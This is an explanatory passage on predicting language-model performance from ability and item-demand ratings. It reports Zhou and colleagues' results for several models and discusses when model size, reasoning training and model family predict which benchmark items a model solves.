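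Suppose an item demands level 4 in science knowledge and level 1 in logic. A model with ability 4 in science and 2 in logic will probably solve it, while a model with 2 in science and 4 in logic will probably fail. Swapping the item's demands would reverse the result. Each model can therefore solve items the other fails, even when their overall scores are the same.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. The table gives the overall scores of nine.

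| Model | Parameters | Trained to reason at length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | no | 15.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 1 billion | no | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 1.5 billion | yes | 35.3% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 3 billion | no | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 7 billion | yes | 55.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 90B | 90 billion | no | 64.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 405 billion | no | 68.3% |
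| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 14 billion | yes | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 32 billion | yes | 74.8% |

Larger models scored higher within the LLaMA and DeepSeek groups, but not across the table as a whole. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason scored higher than a LLaMA model almost 30 times its size. Davinci-002 did worse than a model with one billion parameters, partly because it had not been trained to follow instructions and often repeated the question.

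The 18 scales help explain this. Scores for abilities that depend on knowledge rose with model size and were lower in distilled models. Training in long reasoning raised scores for logic and mathematics, finding relevant information, and understanding what other people think. The evidence for the last of these is thin, since only about 300 items test it.

To predict which items each model would solve, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model on the items' rated demands. They scored each program by how often it ranked an item the model solved above one the model missed, so guessing would score 50%. The programs averaged 84% on items similar to the training data, 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained directly on the questions' text did equally well on familiar items but fell to 79% on new kinds of task.

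Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably the same ranking measure, which is 88% for GPT-4o in the paper, rather than the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

Size is thus a good guide to which items a model solves when the models being compared come from the same family, had similar training and have enough tokens to finish their answers. The items must also depend on knowledge and be neither trivial nor out of reach for all the models. For reasoning problems, it is more useful to know whether a model was trained to reason at length and how many tokens it may use. For a mixture of subjects, the model's family often matters more than its number of parameters.

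Smaller models from a large model's own family are therefore likely to add less to a union than a model from another developer. In *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for mixed families when they paired 71 models and, for each text, kept the result of whichever model in the pair predicted it better. But they picked the best pairs from 1,979 mixed pairs and only 506 same-family pairs, which favours the mixed pairs, and they measured how well models predicted text, not whether they solved benchmark items.
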